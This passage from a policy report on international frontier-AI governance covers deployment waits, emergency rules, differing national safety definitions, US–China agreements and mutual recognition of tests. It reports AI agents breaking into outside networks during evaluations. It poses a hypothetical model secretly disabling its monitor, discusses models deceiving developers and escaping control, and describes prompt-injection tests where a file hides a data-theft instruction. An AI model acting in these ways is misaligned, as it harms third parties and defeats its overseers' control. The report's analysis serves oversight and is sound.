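Gould and Bostock tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. If a new model made research 20% faster, 60 days of work with the old model would achieve as much as 50 days with the new one, so each wait would delay progress by ten days. Amodei's first essay argued for gaining an extra year or two, and Gould and Bostock concluded that the current proposals would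 not achieve that.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Amodei thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

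The wait may be more useful for testing than for slowing progress. The EU code suggests that evaluators need about 20 business days for most tests. That fits easily into a 60-day wait, but Anthropic's current version lasts 14 days and would usually end before outside evaluators had finished. Even 90 days is too short for any of the ordinary revision procedures above. If the tests revealed a danger that the standard didn't cover, regulators would need a quicker procedure or the power to extend the wait.

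A legal version would also have to define when training ends. Developers often train a model in stages, so a developer could avoid the wait by using an unfinished version for research and calling the model complete months later. The waiting period could instead start each time a developer wanted to use a version that scored higher on agreed tests than any version it had already cleared.

### An emergency revision

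In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The invented clause on network attacks would not prevent a similar incident and might contribute to one. It requires evaluators to test a model's hacking ability with its refusals switched off, but it doesn't require them to disconnect the test machines from the internet.

IMO has a sensible definition of an emergency. It allows a change outside the four-year cycle after a serious accident or near miss, if similar incidents are likely across much of the world's fleet and the existing rules are inadequate or missing. Even then, the treaty requires at least 18 months between adoption and effect, which would be useless in this case. A faster procedure for licensees could look like this:

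| Time after the break-in is discovered | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | The licensee reports it to its licensing authority and keeps all records |
| 3 days | Independent experts judge whether other licensees run similar tests and whether the standard covers the danger |
| 7 days | The experts issue a temporary rule that binds every licensee |
| 60 days | Investigators publish what happened, without details that would help an attacker |
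| 90 days | The temporary rule ends unless three of the five licensees vote to keep it |
| 6 months | The licensees adopt a permanent rule by the ordinary procedure |

The temporary rule could ban hacking tests on any machine with a route to the internet and require a person to watch each test and be able to stop it. Britain's AI Security Institute made similar changes after its own agents attacked outsiders. These measures cost little and are easy to reverse, which matters because the experts would be acting before they knew exactly what had gone wrong.

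The rule has to bind every licensee that does the same kind of testing. OpenAI responded quickly by pausing some of its training for two weeks, but the pause didn't apply to anyone else. If the experts could restrict only the firm that had the accident, its rivals would gain and every firm would have a reason to hide the next incident. A licensee that reports promptly should therefore face the same temporary rule as the others, and one that conceals an incident should face a separate penalty.

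Acting quickly is also risky, because the quickest remedy is often the weakest. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the American aviation regulator took only nine days to order new instructions for pilots. The order left the faulty software in place but gave airlines a reason to keep flying the plane, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia the following March. An emergency rule for AI should state what it doesn't fix, and should stop the dangerous activity if the experts can't say whether a smaller measure would work.

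An AI regime would need to let national authorities take stricter measures than the common standard while an emergency revision is under way. The ozone treaty gives its parties the same freedom to go beyond its common rule. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, the EU a day later, and the United States the day after that. If an emergency rule had required all three to agree, the plane would have kept flying until the United States was ready.

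## What different governments mean by AI safety

Governments agree less about what counts as a safety problem in AI than in aviation. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of each other because they all saw its crashes as a safety problem. The United States, China, the European Union and Britain all have official texts on making AI safe, but some of them strictly regulate dangers that others don't consider a safety regulator's job.

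### Six concerns and four governments

| Concern | China | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | Listed in a voluntary framework | Focus of voluntary federal tests | Signatories of the code of practice must assess it | Focus of voluntary government tests |
| Loss of human control | Listed in the same framework | Alignment checks in the voluntary White House accord | Signatories must assess it | The AI Security Institute studies it |
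| Cybersecurity | Binding network and data laws | Focus of voluntary federal tests | Binding duties for the most capable models | Focus of voluntary government tests |
| Fundamental rights | Balanced against the public interest | Left to general law | A stated purpose of the AI Act | Left to general law |
| Political content | Binding rules for public services | Neutrality rule for models that federal agencies buy | No required political line | Outside the institute's remit |
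| National advantage | Official policy pairs development with security | The testing agency must promote American dominance | A goal of industrial policy | Ministers link AI security to growth |

The EU has the broadest definition. Article 1 of the AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. For example, the Act bans most systems that read employees' emotions at work, even though these systems pose no catastrophic risk. But it excludes AI used only for military purposes.

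In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government similarly called for tests of national security risks and told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk.

The four differ most on political content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the state. A 2024 technical document sets out a test for this. Developers draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer, including some about Chinese politics and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so it can't pass by refusing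 everything.

American officials test for almost the opposite. The Action Plan directed the federal testing centre, now called CAISI, to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. In September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. American testers could therefore mark down a Chinese licensee for the same behaviour that helped it win approval from Chinese regulators.

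China's binding rules are strictest about what a model tells the public, while its guidance on models that escape control is voluntary. Foreign negotiators might overestimate what Chinese developers already have to do about frontier risks if they read only the guidance, or wrongly conclude that Chinese officials care only about censorship if they read only the law.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

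The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Official translators use "safety" in the title of China's Food Safety Law and "security" in the titles of its National Security Law and Data Security Law. English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks, so Britain signalled a change of priorities when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Both names can be translated the same way in Chinese.

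A Chinese official who promises AI *anquan* could mean that a model won't escape its developer's control, that hackers won't use it against a power station, or that it won't criticise the Party. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, uses the word for both the protection of water and electricity systems and the danger that AI could threaten human survival (青原, 2026, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, "How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"). The essay also accuses certain countries of extending *anquan* to everything as an excuse for export controls.

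A treaty in both languages would have to list the dangers it covers, because each side could otherwise read its own concerns into the word "safety."

### What counts as an incident

Two governments can use a word with an obvious translation and still mean different duties by it. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government announced one for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese version kept "AI".

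More seriously, neither announcement explains what an incident is, and existing laws differ on what counts as one. California's law on frontier AI includes cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident. China's 2025 rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents cover harm to networks, data and the services that depend on them, as well as attacks that spread illegal content through important websites. Most network operators have four hours to report a larger incident.

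Suppose a model made by Birch, a Chinese licensee, secretly switches off a monitor during ordinary work but damages nothing. This could be a reportable incident under California's definition, but it is much less clearly one under the Chinese rules, because no network or data was harmed. Or suppose attackers use a model made by Alder, an American licensee, to fill a Chinese news site with banned political material. Chinese officials could treat that as a major incident, while American officials might see it as a hacked website and a dispute about speech.

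Two governments that share a hotline for AI incidents could disagree about what counts as an incident, so either might not report an event that the other expects to hear about. A common standard would avoid this by listing the events to report, such as "a model disables its own monitoring".

### China's recent positions

A Chinese standards committee supervised by the internet regulator published the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The second edition, a year later, gave more attention to extreme dangers. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that people could lose control of advanced systems. It also covers more familiar problems, such as leaked data, biased output and harm to employment. The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it does not automatically break the law.

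When Anthropic researchers' warnings about human extinction drew attention in China in September 2026, policymakers there were already preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models partly on security grounds, because defenders can inspect and modify them. Many Western safety researchers worry about open weights because anyone who can modify a model can remove its safeguards.

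China's plans for binding law are less settled. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. These standards could cover training and internal use as well as release. The announcement leaves open whether they will set thresholds for dangerous abilities or mainly extend existing controls on content and data.

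The *Qiushi* essay followed on 16 November. 青原, apparently a pen name, wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that people did not expect, and might even endanger human survival. The journal's website, 求是网, repeated the passage on 27 November in a shorter version of the essay, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so it was probably not an editing mistake.

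Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said the essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports his view but cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The essay doesn't call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

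Much of the essay concerns inequality between countries. 青原 cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large models and 91% of AI venture capital, and argues that poorer countries have little say in the rules. China's answer includes a World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai this year. From this point of view, a safety standard that also restricted access to chips could look like a way to preserve the American lead.

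### What the American administration accepts

The Trump administration has consistently opposed giving an international body authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that after the Washington summit a year later, Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail.

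The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. China's official account of the meeting described no specific mechanism for this coordination. Xi did not offer to let anyone inspect Chinese laboratories, although his position sounds more cooperative than Trump's.

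The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", which seems to contradict his speech. The agreement that followed was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both sides wanted a human involved before any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen points out that neither government has explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Human involvement could mean an officer studying each target for an hour or approving a list of 200 in a minute.

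The administration therefore seems willing to make bilateral promises that let each government interpret and enforce its own commitments. Common rules for licensees would require much more, since foreign officials would help decide what an American company had to do.

### Where the lists overlap

In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Saad Siddiqui, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues compared more than 40 policy and company texts from the two countries in their original languages. They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about unreliable systems and a lack of transparency. That is useful for choosing what to discuss, but two documents that both call for "reliable" AI can require completely different tests.

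More specific frameworks have also converged. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed commitments to test their models for dangers and be more open about them. These resembled the commitments made by a mostly Western group of developers at a summit in Seoul that May. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The dangers it covered included cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, manipulation, and AI that deceives people or does its own research without control.

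Those subjects cover most of the four risks that every signatory of the EU's code must assess. American and British government testers also work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. The common core is therefore serious cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction. The invented clause on network attacks could fit all four governments' concerns without anyone having to agree on what a chatbot may say about Taiwan.

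Scientists from both countries have gone further than their governments. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on five red lines. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek power improperly, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently deceive its designers or regulators.

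The scientists' agreement shows that American and Chinese experts can agree in writing on specific dangers. It's weaker evidence of what the two governments would accept, because the organisers brought together people who already took extreme risks seriously. The scientists also didn't have to decide how many successful break-ins make a model too dangerous, or whose laboratory would have to stop.

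### Amodei's ladder of agreements

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". This is the last of three steps in his September essay, though they need not happen strictly in order.

ABC News describes possible agreements with China, from the easiest to the hardest. Governments could ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons or letting users make them. They could agree to test models for cyber and biological dangers before release, perhaps through a global standards body. Or they could limit how fast AI systems develop better versions of themselves.

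| Agreement | What a government would have to reveal | One way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Ban plainly dangerous uses | Very little about its models | Use AI in a secret weapons programme |
| Test before release | Unreleased models, or reliable results from its own testers | Submit a weaker version for testing |
| Limit self-improvement | How developers use AI in their research | Continue in an undeclared data centre |

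The United States and China could easily sign a ban on using AI for biological weapons because both already belong to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. That treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. An AI agreement would add to the treaty only if it also required developers to block such uses. Outsiders could partly check whether developers did so by downloading open-weight models or using public ones, but this would not show what a government did with its own systems.

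Testing before release would require more of both sides, but not equally. CAISI already tests Chinese models with published weights, while the leading American companies keep their weights secret. A Chinese official could reasonably object to an agreement that relied on voluntary access, because it would mostly confirm what Americans could already find out.

Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Satellites could be used to count missile silos, but they can't show whether a data centre is running a chatbot or designing its successor. Developers on both sides also want what the limit would restrict. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", as jacquesthibs notes, and American laboratories already use AI heavily in their own research.

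jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI to match people but don't yet expect it to surpass them by far. If that is right, a Chinese developer may see self-improvement as ordinary engineering and wonder why anyone would limit it. The *Qiushi* essay suggests that some people in the Party see it differently.

### What governments have agreed to

In September a group of national leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty countries and the European Commission signed the first version, and the number of countries rose to 21 the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa.

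The leaders asked companies for compulsory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access. They asked governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crossed a capability threshold. That institution comes close to the regime this report examines, but the signatories did not commit to creating it. The United States and China did not sign, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) notes, so the call lacked the support of the two governments with the most power over frontier developers.

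Britain was not on the first list, but it signed a more detailed text in November. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

The Paris signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers also promised to have a way to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They made looser commitments to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and to comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The commitment to comply currently adds little for an American company, because no federal authority has set a binding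 standard for frontier models.

The US–China incident channel includes the right two parties but requires less of them. Before the September summit, economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. In the published texts, the governments agreed to create the channel and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, but they did not promise to report any particular event. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

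A hotline can still be useful. If an American laboratory's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that the breach was an accident, not an attack. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before such an event. Officials who have never used the channel may not trust what they hear on it.

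Britain's proposed AI compact would go through the G20, a group of major economies that Britain is due to chair in 2027. The plan's main attraction is that the G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, but the group works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding. If Britain wants both the United States and China to sign, Underdal's law suggests that the text will contain little that either government dislikes.

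### Are values or distrust the obstacle?

One explanation for the lack of common standards is that governments want different things from AI. 青原 argues that the United States and Europe start from individual rights, while developing countries combine those rights with the public interest and put more weight on fair development. According to the essay, these differences lead countries to set different ethical limits on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data.

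This explanation works well for political content, because no test could satisfy both a government that requires a model to support the Party's position and one that counts such support as a defect. It works much less well for biological weapons or a model that attacks its own developer, because neither government's values favour those outcomes. A common standard could avoid most of the dispute by leaving political content to national law.

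Manipulation would be difficult to cover in a common standard. The EU's code requires every signatory to assess it, and 青原 lists the manipulation of public opinion among AI's dangers. But in a test of whether a model could change people's political beliefs, a Chinese official might fail a model that spread criticism of the government, while a European official might fail one that suppressed it. The four governments would probably find it easier to start with a standard that left manipulation out, although the EU would then need to keep its own rule.

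The other explanation is that governments don't trust one another enough to accept the same limits, even where they fear the same thing. The *Qiushi* essay also supports this. It blames export controls and exclusive clubs for declining trust between the great powers, which it says has held back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts thought the curbs could strain the détente. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

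Distrust can prevent an agreement even between governments with identical values. In the version of the earlier dilemma where customers punish a lone cheat, Alder should comply only if it is more than 80% confident that Birch will. If two governments face the same payoffs and each gives the other a 50% chance of complying, neither will comply. An inspection that never makes a false accusation and detects 70% of violations would raise each government's confidence after a clean result to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 77%, which is still too low. If the inspection detected 80% of violations, confidence would rise to 83%, and both governments could comply.

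Better inspections could therefore resolve distrust, but they would not help with a disagreement over values. The Toda Peace Institute, a research body, responded to Amodei in *The limits of a coalition of democracies*. The institute recommends verification methods, based on experience with arms control, that still work when rivals have little trust in each other. It would also give the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy than a group of democracies.

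Distrust explains the agreements so far better than differing values do. The United States and China both fear AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, yet they have agreed only on a communication channel and a military principle, neither of which requires them to reveal much. If values were the main obstacle, we would expect more progress on the dangers that both governments already list.

But distrust of China can't explain why the United States also stayed out of the September call and the Paris Declaration, which several of its closest allies signed. Nor can it fully explain why American frontier developers still face no binding federal safety standard. Besides distrusting China, which might evade regulation, the administration objects to regulation itself. Even a perfect inspection system would be of little use until Washington was willing to impose a rule on its own companies.

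## Mutual recognition or one harmonized standard

Governments that can't agree on one standard can still accept some of each other's tests or licences. A developer that sells its models in ten countries would otherwise have to satisfy ten regulators, often by repeating the same tests. But mutual recognition also gives developers a reason to seek approval wherever it is easiest.

### Four arrangements

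Suppose three countries, X, Y and Z, all want a version of the invented clause on network attacks, which requires extra security once a model breaks into ten of fifty test networks. They could coordinate in four ways.

| Arrangement | How it would apply to the clause | What each country gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One harmonized rule | All three use a threshold of ten | The power to choose any other figure |
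| Common minimum with stricter national additions | No country may go above ten, but X may choose five | The power to be more lenient |
| Recognition of test results | Y accepts a score measured in X, then applies its own threshold | The power to insist on a second test |
| Recognition of the whole regime | A licence from X is valid in Y | The power to refuse a model that X has approved |

Harmonization means replacing different national rules with one common rule. Full mutual recognition means each country accepts approval under another's rules in place of approval under its own. Countries can also combine the two, for example by agreeing on a common minimum and accepting each other's test results.

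### What recognition saves and what it risks

In a simple example, three countries each have one developer, and each developer wants to sell a new model in all three. A full set of tests costs $2 million and takes four weeks. If every country insists on its own tests, the three models need nine sets, which cost $18 million, and each model waits 12 weeks if the tests run one after another. If the countries accept each other's results, three sets are enough, the cost falls to $6 million, and each model waits four weeks. Skilled evaluators are scarce, so the time they save may be worth more than the money, because they could spend that time testing for other dangers.

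The countries don't need the same threshold to do this. For example, X might require extra security once a model breaks into five networks, Y at ten and Z at twenty. If a model breaks into eight, the developer has to add security only for X.

Recognising whole licences is riskier. Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a serious accident under country X's rules, 2% under Y's and 6% under Z's. With one developer in each country, the chance of at least one accident is about 9% a year. If a licence from Z is valid everywhere, the other two developers have a reason to move there, and if they do, the chance rises to 17%. If all three followed X's rules, it would be 3%.

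If X refuses to recognise Z's licences, X's own developer can't move to Z and still sell in X. But refusal gives X little protection from the developer already in Z, because a model that escapes from a data centre there can attack a hospital in X even if no one in X is allowed to buy it.

### The liqueur that was too weak for Germany

Europe's best-known system of mutual recognition grew out of a 1979 ruling by the European Court of Justice. The German retailer Rewe wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20% alcohol, but German law required such fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25%. The court ruled against Germany. Under the resulting principle, a company that lawfully sells a product in one member state may sell it in the others. An importing country can restrict the product only if it shows that the restriction is necessary for a purpose such as public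 health or consumer protection.

Germany had argued that weak drinks would accustom people to alcohol. The court pointed out that Germans could already buy many weak drinks and often diluted strong ones. Germany also warned that the lowest alcohol content allowed anywhere in the Community would become the common standard. The court thought a label showing the drink's strength and origin would protect buyers well enough.

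A label is a good remedy when the person who chooses the product bears most of the consequences, but it would not protect a hospital attacked by a model that somebody else bought.

The EU also has institutions that make recognition safer. A company can challenge a refusal in a national court, which can refer the question to the European court for a binding answer. For many riskier products, including toys and machinery, the EU sets common safety requirements instead of relying on the Cassis principle. The United States and China have no shared court of this kind and no shared minimum rules for frontier AI.

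Even common requirements don't stop companies from looking for the easiest approval. European makers of medical devices can choose a private certifier in any member state, and one certificate opens the whole EU market. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same design faults as a recalled one, and found a certifier in Slovakia willing to approve it. The EU has since tightened its supervision of certifiers.

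An AI regime would also need a different rule for doubtful cases. Under an EU regulation that has applied since 2020, a product can usually stay on sale while officials decide whether to restrict it. That is reasonable for a liqueur, but an AI developer could use the review period to release a dangerous model that nobody could recall.

### Conditional recognition in aviation and medicines

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries must accept each other's certificates for aircraft and crew if the requirements behind them meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that China has written the same condition into its own law. ICAO audits governments, not airlines, and publishes how well each government complies.

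National regulators reinforce those audits. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators and can restrict a country's airlines if their regulator falls short. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, whose airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones until the country regained its top rating in September 2023. A country can also act on its own in an emergency. Trager and colleagues give the example of Britain, which stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015 after a Russia-bound charter flight from there crashed.

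The United States and the EU rely on much of each other's certification work for new aircraft designs. European regulators had accepted most of the FAA's findings on the Boeing 737 MAX, so the FAA's mistake spread to Europe. After the two crashes, European regulators carried out their own review and allowed the plane to fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA did.

Medicines regulators have been slower to trust each other. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed in principle to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but they made little use of it for almost 20 years. Under a 2017 revision, American officials assessed the inspectorate of each EU country separately. They accepted the first eight that November and the last in July 2019. Each side can still inspect a factory itself and can suspend recognition of an inspectorate whose work gets worse. The agreement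 covers only inspections, so neither side has to approve a drug because the other has.

Frontier AI regulators could copy this design by accepting foreign test results and repeating a few randomly chosen tests. Suppose regulator X tests 20 models a year and understates the danger of five. If regulator Y picks four of the 20 at random and repeats the tests properly, it has a 72% chance of picking at least one of the five. Y could then stop recognizing X's results, having run four tests instead of 20.

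Giving foreign inspectors access is riskier for AI than for drugs. A European inspector can visit an American pill factory without learning how to build a weapon, but a Chinese evaluator who tested an unreleased American model with its refusals switched off might learn a great deal about building one. Random checks would be easiest between allies, who already have more reason to trust each other's results.

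### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues, researchers from universities, think tanks and Microsoft, propose extending the aviation model to AI. Under their plan, an International AI Organization would certify countries, and each country would regulate its own developers.

The organisation would write minimum standards together with national regulators, developers and academics. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which every certified country must require three kinds of licence:

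- for developing and releasing any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations;
- for any company that trains models above a set amount of compute;
- for any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, whose operator could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

The figures are examples from 2023, and the first is a tenth of the EU's current threshold. Countries could choose how to apply the standards and could add stricter rules, so the standards would be a common minimum rather than a single harmonized rule.

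The organisation would then check whether each country had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force does something similar for money laundering, judging countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws. A small country without its own AI experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

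Certified countries would enforce the standards through trade. They would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips and models to them. In the strongest version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. If country Z stopped enforcing the standards and lost its certificate, countries X and Y would have to restrict trade with Z. If X kept trading with Z as before, X could lose its certificate too.

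The restrictions apply automatically, so countries that wanted to avoid them would have to organise a change in the rules. With sanctions, the difficulty normally falls on the countries trying to punish an offender, because each hopes that others will bear the burden.

Certifying countries also protects secrets. Only the home regulator would need close access to a developer's models, so fewer foreigners could learn how to copy them. But other countries would have to trust a regulator that may want its own companies to win. Trager and colleagues accept that some good standards would require knowledge of the newest methods, which leading countries may refuse to share. A country could still recommend such a standard without giving the technical reason, though others would find the recommendation less persuasive.

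The plan depends heavily on the largest markets. Trager and colleagues warn that if one key country left the strong version, others could follow one after another. They also leave the organisation's legal form and voting rules open. One suggestion is to reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. That might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would give the most power to the countries whose developers most need supervision.

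Software would be harder to stop at a border than aircraft. If an engineer in Y designs a car part with help from a model trained in Z, a customs officer can't tell by looking at the part. Trade restrictions also do nothing about a model that escapes before anyone sells it, except give countries a reason to prevent the escape. The plan also excludes AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a state-backed developer might avoid the rules by moving its riskiest work into a military programme.

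The record of similar regimes is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, but much of that improvement came from better engines, radar and training. Compliance with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell.

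The plan has a clear advantage over ordinary mutual recognition because a developer that moved to a lenient country would lose its customers in every certified country. Trager and colleagues argue that international trade law would probably allow the restrictions, since it has exceptions for safety and national security as long as governments don't use those exceptions to disguise protectionism.

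### Three institutes test one model

Recognizing test results from different laboratories makes sense only if those laboratories would give the same model similar scores. The international network of AI safety institutes has examined this in three joint exercises. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, in which American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks.

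| Benchmark | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, before corrections | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after corrections | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In mathematics, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their scores still differed by up to 6.5 points. By sharing code and reading the model's answers, they traced the gap to how their software picked out the final answer and how long they let the model write. After corrections, the gap shrank to 1.6 points.

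The gap in reading comprehension scores came from the teams' deliberate choices. The American team had the model reason before answering and spent more time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used simpler instructions. None of the three scores was wrong, because they measured what the model could do with different amounts of help.

Choices like these could decide whether a licensee has to stop. If the reading test had measured a dangerous ability and extra safeguards began at a score of 80, the model would have needed them according to the American team but not according to the British or Singaporean ones. A developer would then want its test done by whichever laboratory would give its model the lowest score. Countries that recognise each other's results therefore need a shared method as well as a shared benchmark. The three institutes discussed registering their methods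 before a test and reporting a range of scores, which would make it harder to pick a convenient score.

The American team also tested Llama in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, so a safety result from an English-speaking country may be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) reports that Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages.

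The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

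The teams first had to agree on what counted as safe. In some of the tests on fraud and leaks, a user gave the agent a harmless task, but a file the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to steal data. An agent that obeyed the instruction failed, and so did one that refused the harmless task. Two AI models judged each run, and people checked their verdicts. Seah and colleagues stress that the main aim was to find problems with the methods, not to compare models.

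These exercises show that institutes can find and fix differences when they share everything. Sharing was easy with Llama because Meta publishes its weights. The institutes have not yet shown they can do this with a secret model and a developer that wants a low score. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published exercise after it. The network's guidance on evaluation, completed a year later, may help, but it is weaker evidence than three laboratories getting the same result.

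### How California can accept federal rules

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, includes a small example of conditional recognition. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal rules meets California's reporting duty for as long as it follows them. If it breaks the federal rules, it also breaks California's law. The office must withdraw the designation if the rules no longer qualify.

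This protects California from a federal rule that is weak from the start or becomes weak later. It doesn't guarantee that California will hear about incidents, because the federal rules don't have to require a report to the state. The route covers only incident reporting, so a large developer must still publish and follow a safety framework, and explain how the framework takes account of national and international standards.

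Mutual recognition is easier when laws are similar. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. But SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and relies on government to check their claims, so two states could accept each other's paperwork without agreeing on how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

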